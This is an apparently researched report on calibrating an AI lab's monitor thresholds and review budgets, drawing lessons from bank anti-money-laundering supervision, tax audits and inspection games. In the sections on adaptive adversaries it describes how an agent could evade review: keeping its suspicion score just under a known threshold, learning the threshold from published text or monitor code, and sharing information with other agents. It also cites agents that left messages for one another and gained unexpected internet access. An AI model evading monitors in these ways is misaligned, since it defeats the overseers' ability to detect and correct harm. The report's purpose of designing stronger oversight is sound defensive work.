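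The proposal is also stricter about who may test a program. It would generally not count the compliance officer as independent, or anyone who reports to that officer, even indirectly, or an outside firm that does other anti-money-laundering work for the bank. By that standard, neither the team that runs a lab's monitor nor a contractor that reviews its alerts could certify the monitor.

Other parts of the proposal would restrain supervisors. FinCEN wants to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their subjective judgment for a bank's reasonable, risk-based choices. Federal banking agencies would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action over money laundering, and would reserve such actions for significant or systemic failures.

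The proposal was still not final in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Public comment closed on June 9. In July, the Federal Reserve published its own version, which leaves out the 30-day notice, and took comments until September 8. The accounting and consulting firm BDO (2026) reported in August that FinCEN had announced no target date for a final rule, and that institutions would have about 12 months to comply once the rule was issued.

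The requirements therefore stood as follows in late 2026:

| Text | Legal force | Status | What it asks of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act and program rules | Binding | In force; changes proposed | Adequate internal controls and independent testing, with no detail on thresholds |
| New York's Part 504 | Binding on the institutions it covers | In force | Thresholds based on risk, documented, tested and kept under analysis |
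| Federal examination manual | Guidance for examiners | In use | Alert volume not set solely by staffing; periodic tests; independent validation |
| 2011 model-risk guidance | Guidance | Replaced April 17, 2026 | Validation and effective challenge |
| 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems | Guidance | Rescinded April 17, 2026 | Periodic tests and independent validation |
| 2026 model-risk guidance | Guidance | In effect | Validation suited to the model's importance; no coverage of fixed rules or generative and agentic AI |

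A bank that doesn't follow guidance can still be penalized if its conduct also breaks the law. In U.S. Bank's case, the caps and the abandoned tests were evidence of legal violations.

### Whether the expectations work

Neither the examination manual nor Part 504 sets a target for precision or detection rate. A target would be hard to enforce because banks seldom learn whether their suspicions were right. According to the 2021 statement, this lack of information could rule out some of the usual ways of testing a model. Supervisors therefore judge how a bank chose and tested its thresholds, but they know much less about how much laundering those thresholds catch.

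Even the share of false alerts depends on which alerts are counted. If an alert is false when it doesn't lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR), about 91% of the alerts in U.S. Bank's look-back were false, but the share was much lower just under the bank's caps.

Supervisors have a reasonable case for accepting many false alerts. Banks do not have to prove a crime, because law enforcement does the investigating, and a report that means little by itself may fit a pattern across many banks. In September 2026, for example, FinCEN published an analysis of investment scams run from overseas scam centers, a pattern too large for any single bank to have seen. According to Morrison Foerster, the analysis drew on 33,904 reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

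The analysis is good evidence that the reports are useful when taken together. It doesn't show how many of them helped an investigator with a particular case, or how many other reports went unused. It also appeared eight months after the period it covered, too late to stop those transfers, though investigators may have acted on some of the reports earlier.

Banks also have reasons to report too much. Federal law protects a bank from civil liability for filing a SAR, and the customer may not be told that one exists, so a needless report costs the bank little beyond the work of preparing it. A missed report can cost far more. The authorities collected more than $613 million from U.S. Bank, or about $289,000 for each of the 2,121 late SARs. Suppose that one missed report in a hundred costs a bank that much, and that preparing a report costs $200. A missed report then costs $2,890 on average,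 and the bank saves money by filing whenever it thinks the chance that a report is legally required exceeds about 7%.

These figures are illustrative, since penalties that large usually punish willful failures, not single mistakes. They show the incentive for defensive filing but don't measure how much of it occurs. To weaken that incentive, regulators instruct examiners in the manual not to criticize a bank that followed a sound process and decided not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or in bad faith. The October 2025 guidance on structuring, described earlier, has a similar purpose. In September 2026, regulators also clarified that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, which could resolve some alerts without a report.

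When Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, it criticized the existing reporting regime as decades old and built on individual reports and outdated technology. It wanted law enforcement to give banks more feedback. Without that feedback, a bank that tunes its thresholds to produce more suspicious activity reports (SARs) per alert is fitting them to its own investigators' judgments. If the investigators overlook a kind of laundering, the tuning will make the bank's monitoring system miss it too.

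Enforcement cases show that written expectations do not guarantee good practice. U.S. Bank kept its caps for years despite the OCC's warnings. The backlogs at Block and Coinbase, both under New York's supervision, grew after Part 504 took effect in 2017. But these cases cannot show how often the expectations lead to good practice, because a bank that lowers a threshold after a bad test result never appears in an enforcement order.

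Supervision also depends on what banks disclose, and U.S. Bank's staff volunteered little. In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay New York $50 million for withholding information from its regulator. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for Swedbank's lack of candor, not for the underlying conduct. Examiners who read accounts themselves rely less on a bank's honesty, so an outside evaluator of a lab's monitor has good reason to ask for raw transcripts as well as summaries.

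### Recording a threshold change at an AI lab

The documentation rules for banks would be useful to a lab even if no regulator required them. In the earlier queueing example, the operator raised the threshold to cut alerts from 505 to 450 a month. A record of that change should give the old and new thresholds, the expected number of alerts, the reason for the change, the person who approved it and a date for reconsidering it. It should also estimate the harm that the monitor will miss as a result.

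That estimate would make a weak reason for raising the threshold easier to spot. The 55 excluded alerts contain about 0.3 harmful trajectories a month. If reviewers catch 80% of the harm they see and each catch averts a $1 million loss, raising the threshold adds about $220,000 a month in expected losses. The company could instead keep the old threshold and a similarly short queue by paying about $3,000 for about 60 more reviews. A manager who wrote down both figures would find it hard to approve the higher threshold except as a stopgap while the company hired reviewers.

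The draft version of Part 504 would have prohibited a bank from raising an alert threshold because it had too few reviewers. The examination manual's word "solely" allows this if the bank has also considered the risk, and that is the better rule for an AI lab. Under a ban, staff would have to keep a threshold that produced more alerts than they could read in time, and some would go unread without anyone having decided which ones.

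Someone outside the monitoring team could later test the decision by reading the roughly 330 trajectories that the change would exclude over six months. If none were harmful, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.9% of such trajectories are harmful. That would rule out a serious misjudgment, such as a true rate of 5%, but it would not confirm the original estimate of 0.5%. If the rate were 0.9%, the excluded alerts would still be well worth reading at $50 each, so a clean result would not justify keeping the higher threshold.

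## Adversaries who adapt to the threshold

A lab that raises its threshold can estimate the extra harm it will miss only if its agents go on behaving as before. An adaptive adversary changes its behavior to avoid detection. Drift is a change in behavior for any other reason, such as a new model or a new kind of task. An operator can correct for drift by recalibrating the threshold on recent data, but this gives less protection against an adaptive adversary, who may respond to the new threshold too.

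Drift and adaptation can be hard to tell apart. When the pandemic closed many cash businesses in spring 2020, US banks saw a significant rise in deposits that customers seemed to have split up to avoid the report banks must file on cash transactions over $10,000. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) suggests that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with those businesses' takings and now had to deposit it some other way. The change looks like drift because the closures caused it, but it is adaptation because the criminals kept their new deposits small to avoid the report.

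### Deposits just under $10,000

In 1970, Congress required banks to report large cash transactions. The $10,000 threshold was public, and by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums to stay below it (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023, *Searching for Smurfs*). Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986. The law applies to anyone who splits up transactions to evade the report (U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). Offenders face up to five years in prison, or ten if they are also breaking another law or if the illegal activity exceeds $100,000 in a year.

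The ban turned avoidance of the threshold into a reason for suspicion. FFIEC's *Appendix G* lists structuring among the crimes that banks most often report suspecting, although deposits just below the threshold can be innocent, like those of the restaurant owner in the earlier example. A lab could likewise treat signs that an agent is trying to avoid review as grounds for a review, whatever else the agent did.

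The currency reporting threshold has hardly changed in more than 50 years. Banks and other institutions filed roughly 167 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties were still pressing for an increase (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

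The Treasury can also order a lower reporting threshold for a limited area and time. From March to September 2026, certain money services businesses near the border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*. Such an order shows the government transactions that normally go unreported, much as sampling below the threshold does. But the order is public, so people can adapt to the lower threshold too.

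### Looking for bunching

When people adjust their behavior to stay on one side of a limit, many end up just inside it, which economists call bunching. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that companies bunched just below that figure to avoid stricter enforcement. An earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, estimated that these companies cut their reported revenue by €101,000 on average, or 1.7%.

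Jensen and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether launderers know a bank's secret thresholds. They count the transactions of each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the range that splitting would affect. The curve estimates how many transactions of each size there would be if nobody were avoiding the threshold. More transactions than expected just below the threshold, and fewer above it, suggest that launderers have learned where it is.

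In simulations, the test always detected splitting that affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it detected splitting in two of three versions with 250,000 transactions and in neither version with 50,000. The team then applied the test to 2019 data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, and found no sign that the thresholds had leaked, though it could have missed a few well-informed launderers.

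A lab could run a similar test on its monitor's scores, but it would detect only large-scale adaptation. In the invented month, 0.1% of the traffic is 1,000 trajectories, a hundred times the number of harmful ones. The test also relies on launderers staying close to the threshold, which they do because every extra transaction takes time and adds risk. An agent may have no such reason to score close to a monitor's threshold.

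### A small inspection game

The mathematics of this problem goes back to work on arms control in the 1960s. An inspection game models an inspector who checks whether another party obeys the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the inspector's aims as deterring violations and, where deterrence fails, detecting them as surely and as soon as possible.

Suppose an agent chooses whether to commit a hidden act, and the operator chooses whether to review its trajectory. The agent gains g if the operator doesn't review the act and loses L if the operator does. (L was the operator's loss in earlier sections but is the agent's here.) A review costs the operator $50, and an unreviewed act costs $1 million. For simplicity, assume that reviewers always recognize the act and prevent the damage.

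| | Operator reviews | Operator does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits the act | Agent loses L; operator pays $50 | Agent gains g; operator loses $1 million |
| Agent behaves | Agent gains nothing; operator pays $50 | Neither gains or loses |

The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. If the operator always reviews, the agent behaves, and the reviews seem a waste of money. If the operator then stops reviewing, the agent commits the act, and reviews become worthwhile again.

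If the operator reviews with probability q, the act brings the agent an average of (1 − q)g − qL. This is zero or less when

q ≥ g / (g + L)

If the agent would lose nine times as much if caught as it would gain if missed, the operator has to review at least 10% of trajectories to deter it. If reviewers recognize only a share r of the harm in the trajectories they review, the review rate q multiplied by r must be at least 10%.

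Under the cost rule, the operator is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when the chance of an act is $50 / $1 million, or 1 in 20,000. At that probability, it loses an average of $50 per trajectory whether it pays for a review or accepts the expected damage. The earlier figure was 1 in 16,000 because reviewers in that example missed a fifth of the harm.

The operator can do better by committing to a review rate in advance. If the agent knows that the operator will review slightly more than 10% of trajectories whatever happens, it behaves, and the operator pays only about $5 per trajectory. Von Stengel shows how an inspector in a game with repeated inspections can use such a commitment to induce legal behavior for as long as inspections remain. The commitment is hard to keep because, once every agent behaves, managers will be tempted to cut the reviews, as U.S. Bank cut its tests.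 Outsiders should therefore be able to confirm that the reviews took place.

The game also shows why a fixed, known threshold is weak. Such a threshold makes q equal to 1 for any score at or above it and 0 for any score below, so an adversary that can keep its score below the threshold runs no risk, however severe the penalty. Random review gives every score some chance of being reviewed.

However, deterring an agent by random review alone takes many reviews. If the company in the invented month chose all 500 reviews at random, q would be only 0.05%, and an agent would have to lose about 2,000 times what it could gain before the risk outweighed the reward.

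An operator can lower the necessary review rate by reviewing more after signs of trouble. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models companies that run AI models for others and put up a security deposit. In one example, the minimum audit rate for honest companies was 37% when audits did not respond to a suspicion signal. A moderate response to the signal cut that rate to 14.5%, and a stronger one removed the need for routine audits. But the signal helps only if cheating makes a company look suspicious, which an adaptive adversary tries to prevent.

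### Allocating alerts against a strategic attacker

Computer security researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which analysts have too many alerts and attackers may know how the analysts choose which to investigate. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) modeled the US Air Force's networks, which produced millions of alerts a day and left thousands to investigate after automatic screening. Analysts usually start with the highest-priority alerts. An attacker who learns this can attack less important systems indefinitely without anyone investigating.

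In their model, the attacker chooses a system and a type of attack, and each type produces high, medium or low alerts with known probabilities. The defender chooses how likely each category of alert is to reach each analyst, given the analysts' skills and the time each investigation takes. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which alerts the analysts will open that day. The defender loses between 1 and 10 points if an attack goes undetected and nothing if it is detected.

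The team compared three policies in 30 randomly generated games with 20 systems, 10 analysts and four types of alert:

| Policy | Defender's average result |
|---|---|
| Random, with probabilities chosen to counter the attacker's best response | −7.52 |
| Highest-priority alerts first | −9.09 |
| Purely random | −9.65 |

The best policy reduced losses by 17% compared with working in order of priority. Purely random choice did worst, so randomness alone does not explain the improvement. The other two policies tended to overprotect some systems and leave others exposed.

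In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) extended the problem to one that unfolds over time. Their attacker sees which alerts are waiting and which analysts have already investigated, and knows the defender's policy but not its next random choice. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender, each repeatedly learning the best response to the other's mix of strategies, until the defender had a policy that worked well against all the attacks found.

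They tested the method on recorded network traffic, with harmless alerts scaled up to resemble a larger network. There were about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in one set of tests the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts in that time. The learned policy did 50% better than spreading investigations evenly over the types of alert, which itself clearly beat following the detection software's built-in priorities. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives.

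The method also held up when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources, performing about 5% worse on network attacks and less than 10% worse on fraud. Preparing for a clever attacker made it weaker against a simple one. When the attacker always chose the most damaging fraud its budget allowed, an older method did 8% to 13% better. But a more careful attacker could make that older method perform nearly 18% worse when the defender's budget was large.

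These attackers were all simulated, and the defenders knew more about them than a lab is likely to know about a misaligned agent. Tong and colleagues also excluded one of eight kinds of network attack because it raised no alerts. The results support randomizing among alerts, but they don't help with harm that never raises an alert.

Finding the exact best policy can take impractically long for large problems, but this matters little in practice. Schlenker and colleagues' shortcut came within 1% of the best result in games small enough to solve exactly. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which considers a defender whose random choices stay hidden, reports average differences below 0.5% in similar comparisons.

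When many people can cheat at once, the auditor's budget matters as well as the policy. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of people who claim benefits. It assumes that if several stable outcomes are possible, the claimants settle on the one worst for the auditor.

An invented example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 200 of them qualify for a higher rate. A false claim to the higher rate gains the applicant $1,000, or costs them $4,000 if an audit exposes it, so audits deter false claims when they cover at least 20% of claims. If only the 200 claim the higher rate, an agency with 100 audits covers half of the claims, which is enough to deter everyone else. If all 1,000 claim it, the same 100 audits cover only 10%, and false claims are profitable on average. The agency needs more than 200 audits to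 rule this out. A lab that sets its review budget in a quiet month could likewise plan for too few reviews.

### When every harmful act scores below the line

In the worst case, every harmful trajectory scores just under the threshold, so reviewers who open only alerts find none of them. Only random review can catch the harm, because it selects trajectories regardless of score.

Suppose that staff read 100 random trajectories out of 1,000,000. Each harmful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. If there are 100 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

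1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If the same thing happened every month for a year, the chance would still be only about 11%. The table shows how the monthly chance depends on the number of reviews and the amount of harm, assuming that reviewers recognize everything they read:

| Random reviews a month | 10 harmful trajectories | 100 harmful trajectories | 1,000 harmful trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
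| 500 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Random review therefore works well against large-scale misconduct but poorly against a few isolated acts. Sampling by permission, as described earlier, improves the odds of catching those acts. If all 100 harmful trajectories were among the 20,000 with access to secret keys or production data, 100 random reviews of that group would include at least one of them about 39% of the time, up from 1%. An agent cannot leave this group by looking less suspicious, provided the operator defines the group by the permissions its systems actually enforce.

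The threshold is still useful in the worst case, because even an adversary that knows the line must stay below it, which may limit the damage it can do. The $10,000 line does not stop launderers, but it forces them to make many small deposits instead of one large one. If the company in the invented month dropped the threshold and chose all its reviews at random, even the most blatant act would have only a 0.05% chance of review. The next section discusses how many reviews to give each method.

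### Whether agents respond to the risk of detection

Inspection games model a player who weighs gains against risks. Money launderers clearly do this, and so do companies near a tax limit. There is weaker evidence that AI agents do. In most of the incidents described so far, the agent seems to have been pursuing its task too persistently or following poorly worded instructions, with no sign that it was weighing the chance of discovery. But an agent that successfully hid its actions would not appear among these incidents, so they can't settle whether AI agents weigh that chance.

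It is also unclear what an agent has to lose. A money launderer fears prison, but an agent that cares only about finishing its current task loses little more than that task when a reviewer stops it. If L equals g, the operator would have to review half of all trajectories to deter such an agent, or 500,000 in the hypothetical month. An agent with lasting goals could lose much more, because the lab might retrain it or withdraw its permissions. Deterrence would therefore work best on agents with lasting goals, which are the most worrying in other respects.

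A model can also adapt without weighing any risk. If a lab's training penalizes only the misconduct that its monitor detects, training may leave undetected misconduct in place or even encourage it. The resulting behavior would look like deliberate evasion. To guard against this, a lab can keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking.

Random review remains useful even if agents cannot be deterred. Its main value to a lab is that staff who find a harmful act can correct the model, its instructions or its permissions, whereas punishing one money launderer does not reform the others.

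### Whether an agent can know the threshold

An agent normally sees neither its suspicion score nor the threshold. Many agents also start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so they cannot learn from experience as a launderer can. Offline review helps because it gives the agent no feedback. Blocking an action while the agent works does give feedback, a disadvantage that the earlier comparison of clearing, reviewing and blocking left out.

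None of these barriers is secure. Models learn from public text, including what labs publish about their monitoring. Agents that write a lab's internal software may have access to the monitor's code or settings. Agents can also share information, as those at OpenAI did in 2026 when they left messages for one another before the Hugging Face breach. Banks have a similar weakness because some employees help criminals, so Jensen and colleagues warn that secret thresholds can give a false sense of security.

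A lab therefore needs a stricter version of the examination manual's advice that only a few people should be able to change the settings. No monitored agent should be able to read the threshold, the scores or the list of trajectories staff have selected for random review. The operator can also vary the threshold at random within a range. A trajectory that scores slightly below the average threshold would then have some chance of review, so knowing the average would be less useful to an adversary.

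### What one catch reveals about other copies

Money launderers differ in skill and habits, so catching one may reveal little about the rest. By contrast, thousands of an AI company's agents may be copies of one model. If copies behave alike in similar situations, one confirmed case is evidence about all of them, and the operator can search past trajectories for the same behavior. Anthropic ran such a search in 2026 for unexpected internet access.

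This similarity makes each catch more valuable, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmful acts committed before the first catch. If each act has a probability q of review, the average number of acts up to and including the first catch is 1/q, however many copies commit them. With 500 random reviews in the invented month, that average is 2,000 acts. Copies that committed 1,000 acts a month would reach it in two months, while copies that committed ten a month would take almost 17 years.

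Similarity among harmful trajectories can also make the threshold less reliable. Suppose each of ten harmful trajectories has a 50% chance of raising an alert. If those chances are independent, all ten go undetected only about 0.1% of the time. If the trajectories are so alike that the monitor gives them the same score, it flags either all or none of them, so all ten go undetected half the time, even though the average detection rate is still 50%. A monitor built on the same model as the agents could make this worse if it shares their blind spots.

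Real copies fall between these extremes because they receive different tasks, instructions and documents. If only a rare situation provokes a harmful act, the act may occur in only one copy. Finding it would reveal little about what the other copies have done, though it would still show what they might do in the same situation. A lab can measure how similar the copies are by running many of them through the situation in which it found the harm and counting how many repeat the act.

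### Secret and published thresholds

The Spanish case supports secrecy, since the companies could not have bunched below a limit they did not know. An Italian tax policy supports disclosure. Italy's tax agency gave small businesses software that estimated how much revenue each should have. A business that declared at least that amount was exempt from one kind of audit. Many businesses bunched at the threshold, as in Spain, but by declaring enough revenue to reach it.

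*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) analyzes more than 26 million of these tax files and estimates that businesses declared 6.3% to 7.7% more revenue than they would have if the thresholds had been secret. The thresholds were public throughout, so the estimate depends on a model of how businesses would have behaved otherwise. A later reform in Italy, which widened the gap in audit risk around the threshold, gives the estimate some support. Reported profits in the affected sectors rose by an average of 16.2% over the six years after the reform. Disclosure also had a drawback, because businesses already above the threshold tended to become less compliant once their exemption grew.

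The two countries got different results because a business in Italy reduced its audit risk by declaring more revenue, which the agency wanted, while a business in Spain reduced its risk by reporting less. Publishing a rule is therefore more likely to help when the easiest way to satisfy it is to behave better.

By this test, a lab can safely publish a rule that agents must get approval before they delete production data, because an agent that follows the rule is safer. A suspicion threshold is closer to the Spanish limit, because an agent can lower its score without doing less harm. A lab has good reason to keep the exact threshold from its agents and the public, but outside evaluators should see it. Otherwise, secrecy could also hide a threshold that managers chose because they were short of staff.

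A lab should still plan for the threshold to leak. In the invented month, the monitor detects 50% of harmful trajectories at the higher threshold, but that could fall to zero if agents knew the threshold and could keep their scores below it. Random review does not have this weakness, as long as nobody can predict which trajectories will be selected. The lab can announce how many trajectories it reviews at random, which may deter some misconduct.

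## Dividing a fixed number of reviews

In the invented month, the company can divide its 500 reviews among the highest-scoring trajectories, a sample from just below the threshold, a uniform random sample of trajectories, and planted cases. Reviewing the highest-scoring trajectories catches the most harm, while the other three uses show what the threshold, the monitor and the reviewers miss, respectively.

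### Two splits compared

Suppose one operator divides the reviews 300/100/50/50 among these uses, in that order, and another divides them 450/25/0/25. Assume the chance of harm falls evenly from 1.5% for the highest-scoring trajectory to 0.5% for the 500th, so the top 500 still contain five harmful ones. Each operator sets the threshold at the last high-scoring case that staff can read and samples from roughly the next 500 trajectories. About 0.5% of those are harmful for the first operator and 0.4% for the second, whose threshold is further down the ranking.

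| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 300 reviews, 3.6 harmful | 450 reviews, 4.7 harmful |
| Just below the threshold | 100 reviews, 0.5 harmful | 25 reviews, 0.1 harmful |
| Uniform random | 50 reviews, almost none harmful | no reviews |
| Planted cases | 50 reviews | 25 reviews |
| Real harm caught in a month, if reviewers recognize 80% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Margin of error on the reviewers' catch rate after three months | 6 points | 9 points |
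| Chance of noticing within three months that harm just below the threshold has risen to 3% | 95% | 66% |
| Chance of finding, within six months, a failure that makes 1% of low-scoring trajectories harmful | 95% | none |

The last two rows assume that reviewers recognize harm in the trajectories they read. Using all 500 reviews on the highest-scoring trajectories would catch 4.0 harmful ones a month, so the first split catches 0.7 fewer and the second 0.1 fewer.

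Whether the extra knowledge is worth that depends on what the operator can do with it. Suppose planted cases show that reviewers recognize only 60% of harm, and a clearer display raises this to 80%. Under the second split, the clearer display adds almost one catch a month, so within two months it makes up for the catches lost during three months of the first split. A sensible course is to use the first split while a system is new, then move most of the sampling back to the highest scores once the results are steady.

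The operator should keep the random reviews, because an agent that adapts to the threshold cannot avoid them. To set a minimum number, the operator can decide how large a failure may go unnoticed and for how long. Finding a failure that affects 1% of trajectories takes about 300 random reviews, or 50 a month for six months. Fifty random reviews a month is far too few for deterrence, but a split of 400/25/50/25 keeps this minimum and still catches 3.6 harmful trajectories a month.

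An operator that can hire more reviewers does not have to make this tradeoff. Replacing the 200 reviews that the first split takes from the highest scores would cost $10,000 a month, while the 0.7 catches are worth $700,000 if each averts a $1 million loss.

### Catching harm now and learning where it is

Tax agencies face the same choice, because audits of suspicious returns bring in money while random audits show how much tax goes unpaid. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) compared ways to choose audits. They took random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew, and let each method pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

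| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly the highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, favoring groups with high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

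Choosing about 10% of the reviews at random reduced the bias by more than half and cost little. The first three methods found different amounts of tax, but those differences could be due to chance. The third method gives each return a known chance of selection, so weighting the results can remove the bias, but single estimates then vary widely. Giving every group a minimum chance of selection reduces that variation.

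A lab would learn much less from the same share, because harm is far rarer than tax errors. Nearly half of the randomly chosen returns needed a correction of at least $200.

Exploration also matters if the lab retrains its monitor on what reviewers find. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer whose claims had two characteristics that each made fraud more likely. When the insurer investigated the most suspicious claim each time, it always chose one with both characteristics at their maximum, so it could learn their combined effect but not their separate effects. Over 1,000 investigations, its fraud model settled on wrong values. The model learned the right values when the insurer instead chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud.

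In the invented month, that rule would assign about 250 reviews to the top 500 trajectories, 150 to those between the report's two thresholds and 100 to those below, because these groups contain five, three and two of the harmful trajectories. Staff would open about three harmful trajectories, instead of the five they would open by reviewing all of the top 500. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which a lab rarely has.

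*Streaming Active Learning Strategies*, a 2018 study of credit card fraud detection, sets aside part of the review budget for exploratory cases, chosen either at random or because the classifier's predictions are least certain. Reviewing uncertain cases can improve the classifier more per review, but it misses any harm that the classifier confidently labels safe.

### Dividing a sample among groups

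Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of reviews. The operator samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its variability:

reviews in a group ∝ N × S

Here N is the number of trajectories in the group and S is the standard deviation of what reviewers measure. For a yes-or-no result with probability p of yes, S is √(p(1 − p)). If the cost of a review, c, differs between groups, the operator divides each group's N × S by √c, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) explain in *TS-Neyman*.

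Suppose the operator pools the first split's 150 below-threshold and random reviews to estimate how many harmful trajectories the higher threshold misses. The 9,500 trajectories between the two thresholds contain three harmful ones, so N × S is about 169. The 990,000 trajectories below both thresholds contain two, so N × S is about 1,407. The rule assigns 16 reviews to the first group and 134 to the second, because the second is a hundred times larger. Even with this ideal division, the estimate has a standard error of about 129 trajectories, while the true number missed is five. When harm is rare, reviews just below the threshold are therefore more useful for deciding whether to move it than for estimating the total it misses.

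The rule works better for common faults. If agents commit minor breaches in 10% of the 20,000 trajectories with access to secret keys or production data, and in 0.1% of the other 980,000, the first group should get 16% of the sample although it makes up 2% of the traffic.

The operator must also estimate S. If a small first sample from a group finds nothing, the estimate is zero, which would end sampling in that group. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that relied on such early estimates could have more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation. Their method instead draws a plausible value of S for each group before every review, so a group with few reviews still has a chance of getting more. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating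 the variances takes so many labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids the need for those labels by having a smaller model answer each question ten times and using that model's uncertainty in place of S.

Neyman allocation can miss a monitor's confident mistakes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies how to check a model update with an AI judge and a few human labels. Neyman allocation rarely sends human labellers the cases that the judge is sure about, yet a single error among them can overturn the conclusion. In the paper's tests, this method used more human labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. The paper's design gives each case a minimum chance of selection that grows with how wrong the judge could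 be. A lab has the same reason to keep reading trajectories that its monitor rates as almost certainly harmless.

### Rules written before the results arrive

To avoid repeating U.S. Bank's mistake, the operator can commit to its responses in advance. For the invented month under the first split, the rules might be:

| What the operator measures | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sample just below the threshold | At least 5 harmful in 300 reviews over three months | Lower the threshold and add reviewers |
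| Planted cases in the review queue | Reviewers recognize 33 or fewer of 50 in a month | Repair the display, training or workload |
| Planted cases sent through the whole system | One that should raise an alert never reaches the queue | Find the fault that day |
| Alerts as a share of review capacity | Above 90% for two months | Hire reviewers |
| Alerts waiting | More than 50, or two days' work | Pause low-priority agents until fewer than 25 are waiting |

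If 0.5% of the cases just below the threshold are harmful, the first trigger goes off by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the share rises to 3%, it goes off in 95% of quarters. The second split provides only 75 reviews of these cases a quarter. A trigger set at two harmful cases would then go off in 66% of quarters after the same rise, and would go off by chance three times as often as the first trigger.

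The cost rule would justify lowering the threshold much sooner, but this trigger is for an operator with a fixed review budget, and it marks the point at which managers must reconsider that budget. If the cases below the threshold turn out to be more harmful than those just above it, the monitor is ranking cases badly, and fixing it matters more than lowering the threshold.

The planted-case trigger goes off by chance in about 1.4% of months when reviewers recognize 80% of harm, and in 84% of months when they recognize 60%. With 25 planted cases and a trigger of 15, the 84% would drop to 58%.

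These error rates hold only if staff wait for the full sample. Zhou and colleagues explain that someone who applies an ordinary test after every new result and stops at the first alarming one will raise too many false alarms. An operator who wants to act early can use a test based on betting. The operator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 6 for each harmful case and by 0.975 for each harmless one, and acts if it reaches 20. Each multiplier is the chance of that result if 3% of cases are harmful, divided by its chance if 0.5% are. If the true share is 0.5% or less, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often staff look. Three harmful cases within the first 96 reviews would be enough to reach 20.

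Using some reviews for samples also shortens the queue for alerts, because samples can wait. In the earlier queueing model, 300 alerts a month take up 60% of capacity and wait about half an hour on average, while 450 wait about three hours. But staff may keep postponing the samples and never read them, so the operator should set a deadline for finishing them.

### Pausing work instead of raising the threshold

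In the earlier queueing example, the operator raised the threshold to cut alerts from 505 to 450 a month, but this did not reduce the harm agents do. Pausing a tenth of the agents' work would shorten the queue about as much. The detection rate would stay the same, and the agents would produce nine harmful trajectories a month on average instead of ten.

A company that pauses agent tasks to reduce alerts loses the value of that work, so it should first pause tasks that raise many alerts and matter little. If it only postpones the tasks, their alerts will arrive later, so the pause helps only if it gives the company time to hire reviewers or fix what is causing the alerts.

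Narrowing permissions can reduce the number of reviews needed while letting the work continue. Suppose 20,000 trajectories have access to secret keys or production data, but 15,000 of them do not need it. Removing that access leaves 5,000 trajectories that could cause a serious loss. Ruling out ten missed cases among those 5,000 would take about 1,300 random reviews, compared with 5,200 for all 20,000.

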